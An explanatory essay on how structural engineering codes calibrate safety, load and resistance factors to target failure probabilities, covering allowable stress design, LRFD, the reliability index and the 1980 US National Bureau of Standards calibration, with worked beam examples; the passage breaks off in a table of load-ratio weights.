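# Calibrating engineering safety factors to target failure probabilities

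## What a safety factor does and what it leaves unknown

A safety factor is the minimum required ratio of a part's nominal strength to the nominal load on it. Engineers include this margin because nobody knows in advance exactly how strong a piece of steel will be, or how hard the wind will blow over the next fifty years. For a long time, the committees that write building codes chose the margin by judgment. From the 1960s on, researchers developed code calibration, in which they set a target probability of failure and use data on loads and strengths to compute the factors that bring designs close to it. Codes in North America, Europe, Australia and Japan now use factors of this kind.

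The question is whether a stated probability of failure can determine a safety margin, or whether the computed factors mostly restate the judgment engineers used before. The answer also matters for AI safety, where some proposals would check an AI system's actions against a world model, which is a model of how those actions affect the system's environment. Any such model will be wrong in places, so it needs its own margin. Whether its builders could set that margin the way structural engineers set theirs depends on details of the engineering, which are easiest to see in a single beam.

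### One beam

A steel beam spans 6 metres between two walls. It carries 4 kilonewtons per metre of dead load, which is the permanent weight of the beam and the floor on top of it, and 6 kilonewtons per metre of live load, which is the changeable weight of people and furniture. A kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms. Both loads bend the beam, and the bending moment is greatest in the middle, where it equals wL²/8 for a load w per metre on a span L. The total load of 10 kilonewtons per metre therefore produces a moment of 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kilonewton-metres. This moment is the load effect, Q, which is the force, moment or stress that loads produce in a part.

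Suppose the steel at mid-span begins to stretch permanently, or yield, when the moment reaches 75 kilonewton-metres. Yielding is then the limit state, the defined condition at which the structure stops being fit for use. The resistance, R, is the largest load effect the part can bear before reaching that limit state, which here is 75 kilonewton-metres. The safety factor is R/Q = 75/45, or 5/3.

The same beam has other limit states. It might sag enough to damage the ceiling below even though the steel is nowhere near yielding. In Special Publication 577 (1980), the US National Bureau of Standards divided limit states into ultimate ones, which involve collapse of part or all of a structure, and serviceability ones, such as excessive deflection, cracking or vibration. In this literature, "failure" means reaching whichever limit state the engineer is checking, even if nothing collapses.

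Both numbers in the ratio are also nominal. The designer computes R from handbook dimensions and a specified minimum yield stress, and Q from loads that a code prescribes, but the real values vary. Theodore Galambos, an engineer, wrote in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972) that designers who use the traditional factor accept that load effect and resistance both have probability distributions, and that nobody knows those distributions. So they take a high load and a low strength and require a set ratio between the two.

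Some of the safety margin comes from the nominal strengths and loads rather than the factor. In the American data that Galambos tabulated in *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), the yield stress of steel flanges averaged 5 percent above the specified minimum, and the largest wind load in a building's fifty-year life averaged 78 percent of the nominal wind load. Two codes could therefore both require a factor of 5/3 but provide quite different margins if they set nominal values differently.

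### Allowable stress design

The safety factor was originally something an engineer could observe. *Safety factors* (Poul Beckmann, 1980) explains that when the only way to learn the strength of a structural element was to break one, the factor was the failure load in the test divided by the load the element had to carry in service. Later, when engineers came to trust their calculations of stress, they applied the factor to the material instead. They divided the material's tested strength by the factor and required the computed stress to stay below the result.

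This is allowable stress design. The designer assumes that the structure behaves elastically, so stress rises in proportion to load. The designer then adds up the stresses from all the loads and compares the sum with a fixed fraction of the material's strength. For the beam above, 45 out of 75 puts the stress at 60 percent of yield.

The fractions varied widely between materials. The National Bureau of Standards lists 0.66 of the yield strength for common steel beams in bending, 0.225 to 0.45 of the concrete's strength for concrete under the American code of 1951, and 0.2 to 0.25 of the short-term strength of small, flawless specimens for timber. The reciprocals give safety factors of about 1.5 for steel, 2.2 to 4.4 for concrete, and 4 to 5 for timber. The profession based the size of these factors on its sense of how variable each material was. The ordering makes sense, since a knotty plank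 is less predictable than a rolled steel section.

Bruce Ellingwood, who led the 1980 study, uses the same stress limit as the beam's in his later retrospective, *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, published by NIST (formerly the National Bureau of Standards). The limit is 60 percent of yield, which gives a safety factor of 5/3. The code's writers chose that factor as a value judgment based on past experience, and nobody knew the risk of failure for a structure designed with it. American bridge designers also worked for decades with factors that code writers had chosen subjectively, according to Dennis Mertz in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008). Experience showed that the bridges were safe, but not how safe they were.

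This approach has real merit because it is simple and the structures designed with it have mostly stood up. Galambos argued in 1972 that the American steel specification, in use since 1921, must carry an acceptable probability of failure, because there had been no serious and consistent complaints. That is a fair argument, but a shortage of collapses only puts an upper bound on the average risk. A code committee cannot learn from it which members have more steel than they need and which are barely strong enough.

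Experience also takes time to accumulate. According to Ellingwood, judgment works well while technology is stable or changes slowly, because a committee can then learn from one generation of structures before it writes the rules for the next. Safety factors mostly fell over the past century, and each reduction relied on experience with structures that had a larger margin. Computers have made the mismatch between precise stress calculations and large safety margins more obvious. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) remarks that it is strange to calculate stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 percent.

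### Where a single factor misleads

Designs with the same safety factor can have different risks of failure, which makes not knowing the risk a more serious problem. Special Publication 577 gives two examples.

The first example is a pair of concrete roofs that must carry the same snow and that satisfy the same allowable stresses. One is a heavy beam-and-slab roof, and the other is a light folded plate (a thin slab that gets its stiffness from its creases). In this example, which uses invented numbers, the nominal snow load is 1 unit, the heavy roof weighs 5 units, the light roof weighs 1 unit, and both have a safety factor of 5/3.

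| | Heavy roof | Light roof |
|---|---|---|
| Dead load | 5 | 1 |
| Nominal snow load | 1 | 1 |
| Total load | 6 | 2 |
| Strength at a factor of 5/3 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Snow load that causes failure | 5 | 2.33 |

If both roofs weigh what the drawings say, the heavy one fails when the snow reaches five times its nominal value, and the light one at 2.33 times. The safety factor applies to the roof's own weight as well as the snow, so the heavy roof gets a large reserve for self-weight, which is unlikely to increase much. Snow load varies more. In Galambos's 1981 table, the standard deviation of dead load is 10 percent of its mean, while that of the heaviest snow load in fifty years is 26 percent. The light roof is therefore more likely to fail, even though both roofs have the same safety factor.

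The second example is worse because the safety factor looks ample but the real margin is tiny. In a tall masonry or concrete structure, the weight compresses the base while the wind pulls up on the windward side. In the bureau's example, the dead load produces 400 pounds per square inch of compression on that side and the wind produces 500 of tension, which leaves a net tension of 100. The material can take 200 in tension, so the safety factor is 2.

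If the wind load rises by a fifth, the tension it produces goes from 500 to 600. The dead load still cancels 400, so the net tension doubles to 200, which equals the strength. The safety factor of 2 has therefore covered a 20 percent error in the wind load. The structure would also fail in the original wind if it were 25 percent lighter than its drawings specify.

In general, if the dead-load stress is D, the wind stress is W and the safety factor on their difference is F, the wind load can rise by a fraction (F − 1)(1 − D/W) before failure. With F = 2, that fraction is 0.2 when the dead load cancels 80 percent of the wind stress and 0.05 when it cancels 95 percent, so the same factor protects less as the calculated loads come closer to balancing.

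The bureau's real-world example is the Ferrybridge power station in Yorkshire, where three cooling towers collapsed in a gale on 1 November 1965. The bureau cites a paper by the engineer D. E. Allen for the view that counteracting loads caused the collapse. The 20 percent figure comes from the worked example, not measurements at Ferrybridge.

Other accounts put more weight on the wind. According to *Ferrybridge C Power Station* in Grace's Guide, the designers had allowed for speeds above the 85 miles per hour of that day, but only as averages over one minute. They neglected shorter gusts, and the grouping of the towers made matters worse. These explanations are compatible, because misjudging the wind is an ordinary mistake and a thin shell that relies on its own weight to counteract the wind has little margin for it.

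Lord Stonham, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in May 1966 that the committee of inquiry could not yet name the cause with certainty but thought defects in materials or workmanship were unlikely to be the main cause (Hansard, Lords, 1966). The committee's interim recommendations were largely to make the concrete much thicker all the way up, which adds both strength and dead load. By November, after the committee's final report, the authorities were examining every tower of 250 feet or more at some 31 stations and had restricted work near the towers in high winds (Hansard, Commons, 1966).

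### Several factors, and probability

Both defects come from applying one safety factor to loads that behave differently. The obvious solution is to give each load its own factor, and engineers were trying that well before the Ferrybridge collapse.

Some of the earliest codes of this type came from eastern Europe, as *Hungarian Experience in Structural Design Coding* (Szalai and Lenkei, 1992) describes. In 1938 the Soviet Union replaced allowable stresses in concrete with a single factor against failure, between 1.5 and 2.4 depending on the loads and on how the part would fail. In December 1950 Hungary issued rules for reinforced concrete with separate factors on loads and materials. Following an earlier book by Max Mayer, the rules also accounted for variation in strength by dividing a material's average strength by 1 + 3s, where s measures that variation.

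Leading Hungarian engineers disliked the change, and its advocates got it through partly by invoking Soviet experience. Two years later, at a heated meeting in Moscow, the Soviet engineer A. A. Gvozdev defended a similar draft by pointing to two Hungarian students in the room, whose country had used the method without difficulty. The Soviet code followed in 1955. (Beckmann says that the Danish foundation code was the first in Europe to adopt separate factors fully, which is hard to square with the Hungarian date.)

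In Britain, Alfred Pugsley proposed multiple factors at about the same time, and discussions within the American Concrete Institute led to a code with separate factors on strength and on each load. The probability theory came from aircraft design, which during the Second World War had persuaded some engineers that they could treat loads and material strengths statistically. Soon after the war, professional bodies in Britain and the United States each set up a committee on structural safety. Galambos notes that each committee had at least one member from aircraft design.

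The British committee produced the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Report on Structural Safety* (1955), which argued for more rational methods and declined to recommend numerical load factors. The American committee's findings appeared in 1956 and included a paper by Alfred Freudenthal that many in the field came to regard as the basic text. He treated R and Q as random variables and sought the probability that Q exceeds R, which later engineers usually expressed through a number called the reliability index.

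The format that eventually joined the two lines of work is load and resistance factor design, or LRFD. It requires that

φRₙ ≥ γ₁Qₙ₁ + γ₂Qₙ₂ + … + γₖQₙₖ

Here Rₙ is the nominal resistance for the limit state being checked. The resistance factor φ, normally below 1, allows for the possibility that a part is weaker than calculated. Each Qₙᵢ is the nominal load effect of one type of load, such as dead load, live load, snow or wind, and k is the number of types acting together. Each γᵢ is the load factor for that type, usually above 1 and larger for less predictable loads. Such factors are called partial factors in the Eurocodes, the European structural standards. A designer can use the inequality without calculating any probabilities.

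A load that helps the structure gets a factor below 1, and this reveals the problem in the wind example. With the American factors of 1980, 0.9 on a helpful dead load and 1.3 on wind, the net tension to check is 1.3 × 500 − 0.9 × 400 = 290 pounds per square inch. The material can take only 200, so a design that passed with a safety factor of 2 now fails, even before φ reduces the strength.

But the inequality can be used with any factors, including guesses. The 1977 American concrete code required 0.9R ≥ 1.4D + 1.7L for bending under dead load D and live load L. This gives an overall factor of about 1.56 for a beam with only dead load and 1.89 for one with only live load. The factor is rightly higher for live load, but the National Bureau of Standards judged that committees had picked such values more or less subjectively.

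The European Concrete Committee had some statistics when it introduced partial factors of about 1.5 on concrete strength and 1.15 on reinforcement in the 1960s. It also wanted new designs to be about as safe as the old ones, which led to a factor of about 1.5 on the loads. Beckmann judged the result no more rational than the old method in the safety it provided.

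## Failure probability and the reliability index

To choose factors that deliver a particular level of safety, a code committee needs a way to measure how safe a design is. Freudenthal measured safety by the probability that the load effect exceeds the resistance.

Imagine a large number of beams that different contractors build from the same drawings. Each has a slightly different resistance R, and each meets a different largest load effect Q during its life. A beam fails if its R is less than its Q. If R and Q are independent of each other, the probability of failure is

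P_f = ∫ F_R(q) f_Q(q) dq

Here f_Q(q) is the probability density of the load effect at q, and F_R(q) is the probability that the resistance is below q. The integral multiplies the likelihood of each possible load effect by the probability that the beam is too weak for it, then sums the products.

Failures come from unusually high loads meeting unusually low strengths, but few tests or load surveys record values that extreme. The National Bureau of Standards noted in 1980 that engineers often know only the mean and variance of a quantity with any confidence. Real limit states also depend on many variables, and computing the full integral was usually impractical at the time.

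### A margin in standard deviations

*A Probability-Based Structural Code* (Cornell, 1969) built a code format on means and standard deviations alone. It also used them to describe what Cornell called professional uncertainties, such as workmanship and simplified analysis, which have no simple probability distribution.

His index starts from the margin M = R − Q, which is negative when the beam fails. Write μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. The mean of the margin is μ_R − μ_Q. If R and Q are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the margin is √(σ_R² + σ_Q²). The reliability index is the first divided by the second:

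β = (μ_R − μ_Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

It is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure. If R and Q both have normal distributions, M does too, and the probability that M is negative is exactly

P_f = Φ(−β)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

The 6-metre beam from the previous section has a nominal resistance of 75 kilonewton-metres and a nominal load effect of 45. If its actual resistance averages 80 with a standard deviation of 8, and its actual load effect averages 45 with a standard deviation of 6, the margin has a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10. β is then 3.5, and the probability of failure is about 1 in 4,300. If the standard deviation of the load effect were 12 instead, β would drop to 2.4 and the probability of failure would rise to about 1 in 130, although the safety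 factor would still be 5/3.

A normal distribution allows negative values, which make no sense for the strength of a beam. Many engineers therefore prefer the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal. R is less than Q exactly when ln(R/Q) is negative, so the same reasoning applies to the logarithms. The standard deviation of ln R is close to V_R, the coefficient of variation of R, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The same is true of Q, and the index becomes

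β = ln(μ_R/μ_Q) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

This approximation works when both coefficients of variation are below about 0.30. For the beam, V_R is 0.10 and V_Q is 0.133, which gives β = 3.45, close to the earlier answer. The developers of LRFD for American steel buildings used this approximation.

The lognormal formula also gives the extra strength needed to raise the reliability index. With the beam's variabilities, the denominator is 1/6, so each additional unit of β multiplies the required ratio of mean strength to mean load by e^(1/6), or about 1.18. Raising β from 3 to 4 therefore takes about 18 percent more strength and cuts the calculated probability of failure from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 32,000.

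### What the values of β correspond to

The table uses Φ(−β) to convert some common values of β into failure probabilities. The first three values are averages that the National Bureau of Standards found in American building practice, for a 50-year period. The last two are the Eurocode's recommended minimums for the middle of its three reliability classes, as listed in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* (de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars, 2023).

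| β | Probability of failure | About 1 in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.040 | 25 | American designs with earthquake load |
| 2.5 | 0.0062 | 160 | American designs with wind load |
| 3.0 | 0.00135 | 740 | American designs with dead load plus live load or snow |
| 3.5 | 0.00023 | 4,300 | The 6-metre beam |
| 3.8 | 0.000072 | 14,000 | Eurocode minimum over 50 years |
| 4.7 | 0.0000013 | 770,000 | Eurocode minimum over 1 year |

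Galambos gave the rule of thumb that each unit increase in β lowers the failure probability by very roughly one order of magnitude. The reduction is larger at the values codes use. Raising β from 2.5 to 3.5 divides the probability by 27, and the factor grows at higher values of β. The University of British Columbia's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) include a graph that marks the shortcut P_f = 10^(−β) as wrong. The shortcut is nearly right at β = 3, but at β = 4.7 it overstates the probability by a factor of 15.

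The probabilities in the table are exact only if the margin is normally distributed. Engineers who do not know the distributions can still use β to compare designs, and they call the corresponding probability notional.

The index also does not measure how severe a failure is. Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025), in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, simulated two systems that each failed about 1 percent of the time, so both had a β of about 2.33. When the first system failed, its resistance fell short of the load by 1.01 units on average. The second system, which had occasional extreme loads, had an average shortfall of 2.08 units. Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point*, make the same objection and add that a slow, visible failure differs from a sudden one even if both are equally likely. Both papers propose extra indices to report alongside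 β.

### Two answers for one beam

A more basic flaw in Cornell's method was that β could depend on how an engineer wrote the limit state. R − Q = 0 and ln(R/Q) = 0 are equivalent ways to write it, since both hold when the resistance R equals the load effect Q. In *Invariance Problem*, Haukaas (2024) works through a case in which R has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, Q has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.5. The first equation gives β = 1.15 and the second gives 0.92, which correspond to failure probabilities of 12 percent and 18 percent under a normal distribution.

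The National Bureau of Standards found the same problem in an ordinary steel beam. The beam must carry a fixed moment of 1,140 kip-inches (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). Its yield stress averages 38 kips per square inch, with a coefficient of variation of 0.10. Its plastic section modulus, the cross-section property multiplied by yield stress to give bending strength, averages 54 cubic inches, with a coefficient of variation of 0.05.

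An engineer can define failure by comparing moments (yield stress × modulus − 1,140 < 0) or stresses (yield stress − 1,140/modulus < 0). The first gives β = 3.97 and the second gives 4.28, so the notional failure probability differs by a factor of nearly four for the same piece of steel.

The discrepancy arises because the early method replaced any limit state that wasn't a simple sum with a straight-line approximation, using the slope at the point where every variable has its mean value. Two equivalent formulas give the same failure boundary but can have quite different slopes at the mean point, which in a safe structure is far from that boundary. The bureau added that some linear formulas have the same problem, for instance when loads counteract each other.

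Researchers at the time knew about this flaw. According to Der Kiureghian's *Structural and System Reliability*, a 1974 paper by Alfredo Ang and Cornell fully developed the mean-based method and acknowledged the flaw in a discussion at the end. Another paper had solved the problem four months earlier.

### The shortest distance to failure

In *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format*, Hasofer and Lind (1974) claimed that their reliability index stays the same when the failure criterion is rewritten in any way consistent with algebra and mechanics.

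Their method first puts every variable on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

x = (X − μ_X) / σ_X

On this scale, the origin represents the structure with every variable at its mean, and a distance of 1 along any axis is one standard deviation. The combinations of values at which the structure just fails form a surface (a line or curve if there are only two variables). The Hasofer–Lind index is the shortest distance from the origin to that surface. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form doesn't move the surface, so the index stays the same.

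For the 6-metre beam, let r and q be the standardised resistance and load effect, so that R = 80 + 8r and Q = 45 + 6q. Failure begins where the two are equal, which is the line

8r − 6q + 35 = 0

The distance from the origin to this line is 35/√(8² + 6²) = 3.5, the same as Cornell's index. The two methods agree whenever the limit state is linear and the engineer writes it as a difference. For the bureau's steel beam, the moment and stress formulas describe the same curve, so the shortest distance from the origin is 4.26 with either formula.

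The closest point on the surface is the design point, which the bureau called the checking point. If the variables are normal and independent, the probability density falls steadily with distance from the origin, so the design point is also the most likely combination of values at which the structure reaches its limit state. For the 6-metre beam, it lies at r = −2.8 and q = 2.1, where the resistance has dropped to 80 − 8 × 2.8 = 57.6 kilonewton-metres and the load effect has risen to the same value, 45 + 6 × 2.1 = 57.6.

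If the surface is curved, engineers approximate it with the flat surface that touches it at the design point, where failure is most likely, and again take Φ(−β) as the failure probability. They call this the first-order reliability method. The bureau thought the remaining error was small compared with the uncertainty in the data, except for strongly curved surfaces, which occur in some buckling problems.

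Variables that aren't normal need one more step. The bureau's method replaces each with a normal distribution that has the same density and the same cumulative probability at the design point. But the design point depends on the replacements, so the calculation goes in cycles:

1. Guess β and the design point.
2. Find the equivalent normal distributions there.
3. Work out the slopes of the limit state and use them to find a new design point, repeating from step 2 until the direction from the origin to the point settles.
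4. Solve for the β that puts the point on the failure surface, and repeat until β stops changing.

Five cycles are normally enough. For the steel beam, the bureau treated yield stress as lognormal, started from a guess of 3.0, and got 5.00, 5.14 and 5.14 in successive cycles. Treating yield stress as normal gives the 4.26 above, so the assumed distribution matters more here than the choice of formula.

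### From the design point to a factor for each variable

The direction from the origin to the design point shows how much each variable contributes to the risk. Dividing each of the point's coordinates by β gives the sensitivity factors, α. For the 6-metre beam, they are 2.8/3.5 = 0.8 for resistance and 2.1/3.5 = 0.6 for load effect, ignoring signs. Their squares always add up to 1, and here they are 0.64 and 0.36, so resistance accounts for 64 percent of the variance in the margin. To make the beam more reliable without adding steel, an engineer would do better to reduce the variation in its strength than to reduce the variation in the load by the same proportion.

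Sensitivity factors also turn β into a separate safety factor for each variable. If φRₙ in the LRFD check is the resistance at the design point and γQₙ is the load effect there, a beam that just passes has exactly the chosen β. For normal variables, this means

φ = (μ_R/Rₙ)(1 − α_R β V_R)

γ = (μ_Q/Qₙ)(1 + α_Q β V_Q)

For the beam, φ is (80/75)(1 − 0.8 × 3.5 × 0.10) = 0.77 and γ is (45/45)(1 + 0.6 × 3.5 × 0.133) = 1.28. Both sides of the check come to 57.6. The unrounded ratio γ/φ is 5/3, the beam's original safety factor, so the calculation has split that factor into a part for strength and a part for load.

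A variable gets a factor far from 1 if it varies widely and strongly affects the margin. The factors also depend on the nominal values, since a code that specifies a higher nominal wind load needs a smaller factor to reach the same design point.

The sensitivity factors differ from one structure to the next, so the Eurocode, which has to cover many structures, gives default values of 0.8 for resistance and 0.7 for load effect. With β = 3.8 and normal variables, the design resistance is 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below its mean, and the design load effect is 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66 standard deviations above its mean. De Vries and colleagues computed factors of 0.78 and 0.62 for a concrete bridge with a span of 50 metres, so the defaults are slightly conservative for that bridge. The extra margin arises because the squares of the default values add up to 1.13 instead of 1.

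### A two-span steel beam

Galambos applied the lognormal formula to a real design problem in 1981. A continuous steel beam crosses two 28-foot spans, and the next beam is 32 feet away. The floor weighs 57.5 pounds per square foot. The basic live load is 50 pounds per square foot, but the code reduces it to 30 because a large floor is unlikely to be fully loaded all at once.

Galambos used three methods to choose a beam for these loads. Under the older elastic rules, the designer finds the largest moment, 3,115 kip-inches at the middle support, takes nine-tenths of it, and keeps the stress below 0.66 of the yield stress. This requires an elastic section modulus of 118 cubic inches, and he chose a 21-inch beam with a modulus of 127 cubic inches and a weight of 62 pounds per foot.

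To find β for this beam, he needed its real strength. The nominal strength is the plastic section modulus of 144 cubic inches times the specified yield stress of 36 kips per square inch, or 5,184 kip-inches. He then corrected for three differences between calculation and reality:

| Ratio | Mean | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Strength in tests / predicted strength | 1.06 | 0.07 |
| Actual yield stress / specified yield stress | 1.05 | 0.10 |
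| Actual section modulus / handbook value | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The first row comes from 41 beam tests. Galambos acknowledged that the values involved some judgment. The combined coefficient of variation is √(0.07² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.13, and he put the mean resistance at 6,065 kip-inches.

On the load side, dead load contributes a mean of 1,559 kip-inches and the largest live load in 50 years contributes 774, for a total of 2,333. Dead load has a coefficient of variation of 0.10 and live load has one of 0.25. Weighted by their sizes, they give V_Q = √((0.10 × 1,559)² + (0.25 × 774)²)/2,333 = 0.11. The index is therefore

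β = ln(6,065/2,333) / √(0.13² + 0.11²) = 0.955/0.170 = 5.6

The second method was plastic design. A continuous beam doesn't collapse when the steel over the middle support yields, because the rest of the beam can take more of the load, and plastic design counts this reserve. The designer multiplies all the loads by 1.7 and checks that the beam can carry them without collapsing, which here requires a plastic section modulus of 101 cubic inches. An 18-inch beam weighing 50 pounds per foot has exactly that, and its β is 3.5.

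The third, LRFD, applies factors of 1.2 to dead load, 1.6 to live load and 0.85 to resistance, which gives a requirement of 99 cubic inches. The designer picks the same 18-inch beam, so β is again 3.5.

The elastic design uses 24 percent more steel than the other two. Its notional failure probability is around 1 in 90 million, compared with 1 in 4,300 for the others.

Galambos made an arithmetic slip in calculating the figure of 6,065. He used 1.17 for the product of the three ratios in the table, which is 1.11. With 1.11, the indices would be about 5.3 and 3.2. The difference between them would still be about 2.1, since it depends only on the ratio of the two section moduli, 144/101, and the variabilities. Differences in β between designs are often more robust than the values themselves, because an error in a shared assumption tends to cancel out.

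### One year and fifty years

A probability of failure applies to a stated length of time, called the reference period. The longer a structure stands, the larger the worst load it is likely to meet. In the traffic model that de Vries and colleagues used for their 50-metre bridge, the heaviest load in one year averages 51.5 kilonewtons per metre, and the heaviest in 50 years averages 62.1. A bridge therefore has a higher β for one year than for 50.

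The Eurocode's annual value of 4.7 and its 50-year value of 3.8 are meant for the same structure. An annual β of 4.7 corresponds to a failure probability of 1.3 in a million. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of surviving all 50 is the annual chance of survival multiplied by itself 50 times, so

P₅₀ = 1 − (1 − P₁)⁵⁰ = 1 − (1 − 0.0000013)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000065

This corresponds to β = 3.83, which rounds to 3.8. The match is less close in the Eurocode's other two classes. In the lowest class, an annual β of 4.2 converts to 3.2 over 50 years, while the code lists 3.3. In the highest, 5.2 converts to 4.4, while the code lists 4.3.

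Independence between years would require the structure to have a new random strength, as well as a new random load, every year. A real bridge keeps the strength it had when it opened. De Vries and colleagues point out that its self-weight and any error in the engineer's model also stay the same. Only the variable part of the load is redrawn each year.

If nothing changed from year to year, the structure would either fail in its first year or never fail. Its failure probability over 50 years would then equal its failure probability in the first year, so β would be 3.8 for both periods. The first-year failure probability would be 55 times the annual probability at a β of 4.7. Real structures fall between this extreme and full independence between years.

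De Vries and colleagues calculated the probability that a concrete bridge would fail in each year, given that it had survived until then. The bridge's self-weight made up 70 percent of the load, and its strength was set so that it just met a requirement for a fixed period. They assumed that the bridge doesn't deteriorate and that traffic doesn't grow. The risk was highest at the start, because bridges that are too weak tend to fail early and those that remain are stronger on average.

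The table uses three requirements of Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency. The third column converts each requirement by treating the years as independent, and the last column gives the lowest annual β that de Vries and colleagues computed.

| Requirement | β and reference period | Annual β if years are independent | Lowest annual β computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, secondary roads | 2.5 over 15 years | 3.3 | 2.8 |
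| Continued use | 3.3 over 30 years | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| New structures | 4.3 over 100 years | 5.2 | 4.9 |

For continued use, an annual β of 3.7 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 9,300. The first year therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk over the whole 30 years, rather than the thirtieth expected if failures in different years were independent.

Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder note in *Target reliability of new and existing structures* that codes usually recommend values of β for one year or 50 years without explicitly linking them to how long the structure should last. This omission matters most for old bridges. If a bridge is corroding or its traffic is getting heavier, the risk is concentrated in its final years, so it can meet a 50-year requirement because its early decades were safe and still be unacceptably dangerous at the end. De Vries and colleagues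 therefore argue for annual requirements that a structure must meet in every year of its remaining life.

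## Computing load and resistance factors from a target

The reliability index describes a single design, and the design point gives load and resistance factors that are exact only for that design. A code's factors apply to every beam, column and wall that engineers design with it, so a code committee has to find one short list of factors that brings all of them acceptably close to the target reliability.

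The National Bureau of Standards worked out such a list for American buildings in Special Publication 577. Ellingwood brought Galambos, Cornell and James MacGregor, a concrete specialist, to the bureau in the summer of 1979 to develop it. Committees for individual materials were already moving towards their own probability-based rules, and NIST's retrospective describes the danger that each would invent its own load requirements. Most buildings combine several materials, and an engineer can't easily design a steel frame for one set of loads and its concrete floors for another.

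The four engineers therefore proposed a single set of load factors for A58, the national standard that prescribed loads for buildings of every material. The committees for steel, concrete, timber and masonry would keep control of the resistance factor φ.

### Data on loads and strengths

The team first collected statistics, mostly from published studies and from the A58 subcommittees responsible for each load. The table gives the values for the largest load in 50 years.

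| Load | Mean / nominal | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Live | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Wind | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Earthquake | Depends on site | Above 1 |

Some of these numbers were already partly based on judgment. Most published studies put the mean dead load equal to its nominal value, but the team used 1.05 times nominal because many professionals felt that designers tend to underestimate the weight of a building. Where measurements were scarce, the team allowed an engineer to estimate from experience the range that should contain about 95 percent of values, and took about a quarter of that range as the standard deviation. The team also added an allowance for errors in the models.

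The team calculated strength by multiplying the nominal resistance by the same three ratios Galambos used for his two-span beam. This gave an ordinary steel beam a mean strength of 1.07 times nominal and a coefficient of variation of 0.13. A concrete beam without stirrups (the steel loops that resist shear) had a mean shear strength of only 0.93 times nominal and a coefficient of variation of 0.21.

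Combining loads that vary over time was a further problem, because the worst wind and the heaviest crowd are unlikely to occur together. The team used Turkstra's rule, which assumes that the total load is greatest when one load is at its lifetime maximum and the others are at their ordinary values for a random moment. In an office with a basic live load of 50 pounds per square foot, the live load at a random moment averages only 12. The rule can understate the risk when two loads come close to their maximums together, but other research had found it a good approximation in many practical cases.

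### Measuring the existing codes

Next, the team calculated β for members that just met the codes of the late 1970s. For each type of member, it chose a ratio of live load to dead load, found the smallest strength the code allowed, and computed β from the statistics. It then repeated the calculation for other ratios, loads and materials.

Typical concrete beams had a β of 2.8 under dead and live load and 3.1 under dead load and snow. Steel beams had 2.5 and 2.9 under the same loads. Other members were far from these values. A brick wall in compression had a β of 7.4 with inspected workmanship and 4.7 without inspection, while a concrete beam with the minimum number of stirrups had a β of 2.0 in shear.

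The team then set its targets at the averages for existing practice, which were 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 with wind and 1.75 with earthquakes. The report's glossary likewise defines calibration as adjusting a new standard until it is about as reliable as a current one.

### Why fixed factors miss the target

A rule with fixed factors can't give every design the same β. *Calibration to Determine Load and Resistance Factors for Geotechnical and Structural Design*, by Allen, Nowak and Bathurst (2005), distinguishes Level I methods, which express safety through factors, from Level II methods, which calculate β. Fully probabilistic Level III methods need more data than engineers usually have. The bureau's team used Level II calculations to choose factors for a Level I code.

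The ideal factors change with the ratio of live load to dead load because the sensitivity factors change. For steel beams with the statistics above, a target β of 3 and, for simplicity, normal distributions, the design-point formulas give a factor of 1.14 on dead load and 1.24 on live load when the live load is half the dead load. When the live load is five times the dead load, the factors are 1.07 and 1.47, because live load then causes more of the variation in the margin.

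A single safety factor keeps β much less uniform across load ratios than two load factors do. The next table uses the same statistics with the lognormal formula for β. The second column applies one safety factor of 1.74 to both loads. The third applies 1.2 to dead load and 1.6 to live load, with φ = 0.83. Both rules give a β of 3.0 when the live load is 1.5 times the dead load.

| Live load / dead load | β with one factor | β with two load factors |
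|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

With one factor, the notional failure probability at the bottom of the table is about 28 times that at the top, but with two load factors it is less than three times as high.

More factors would bring the designs closer to the target, but each one makes the code harder to use. The team compared several formats for buildings that carry dead, live, wind and snow loads. The format in the Canadian building code could require a designer to check 14 combinations of loads, and the European Concrete Committee's could require 32. An earlier American proposal for LRFD required only four, because it listed the important combinations explicitly. The team kept the explicit list and borrowed the European practice of writing the smaller load as a fraction of its nominal value.

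### The search for the best factors

To choose the factors, the team needed a measure of how far a rule misses its target. For each design situation i, let Tᵢ be the nominal resistance needed to reach the target β, and let Rᵢ be the nominal resistance that the simple rule requires. For dead load D and live load L,

Rᵢ = (γ_D Dᵢ + γ_L Lᵢ) / φ

The best factors are those that minimise

I(φ, γ) = Σᵢ pᵢ (Tᵢ − Rᵢ)²

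where pᵢ is the weight given to situation i. The weights are meant to reflect how common each ratio of loads is. The table shows them, in percent, for three materials under dead and live load.

| Live load / dead load | Steel | Reinforced concrete | Masonry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 45 | 36 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 10 | 6 |
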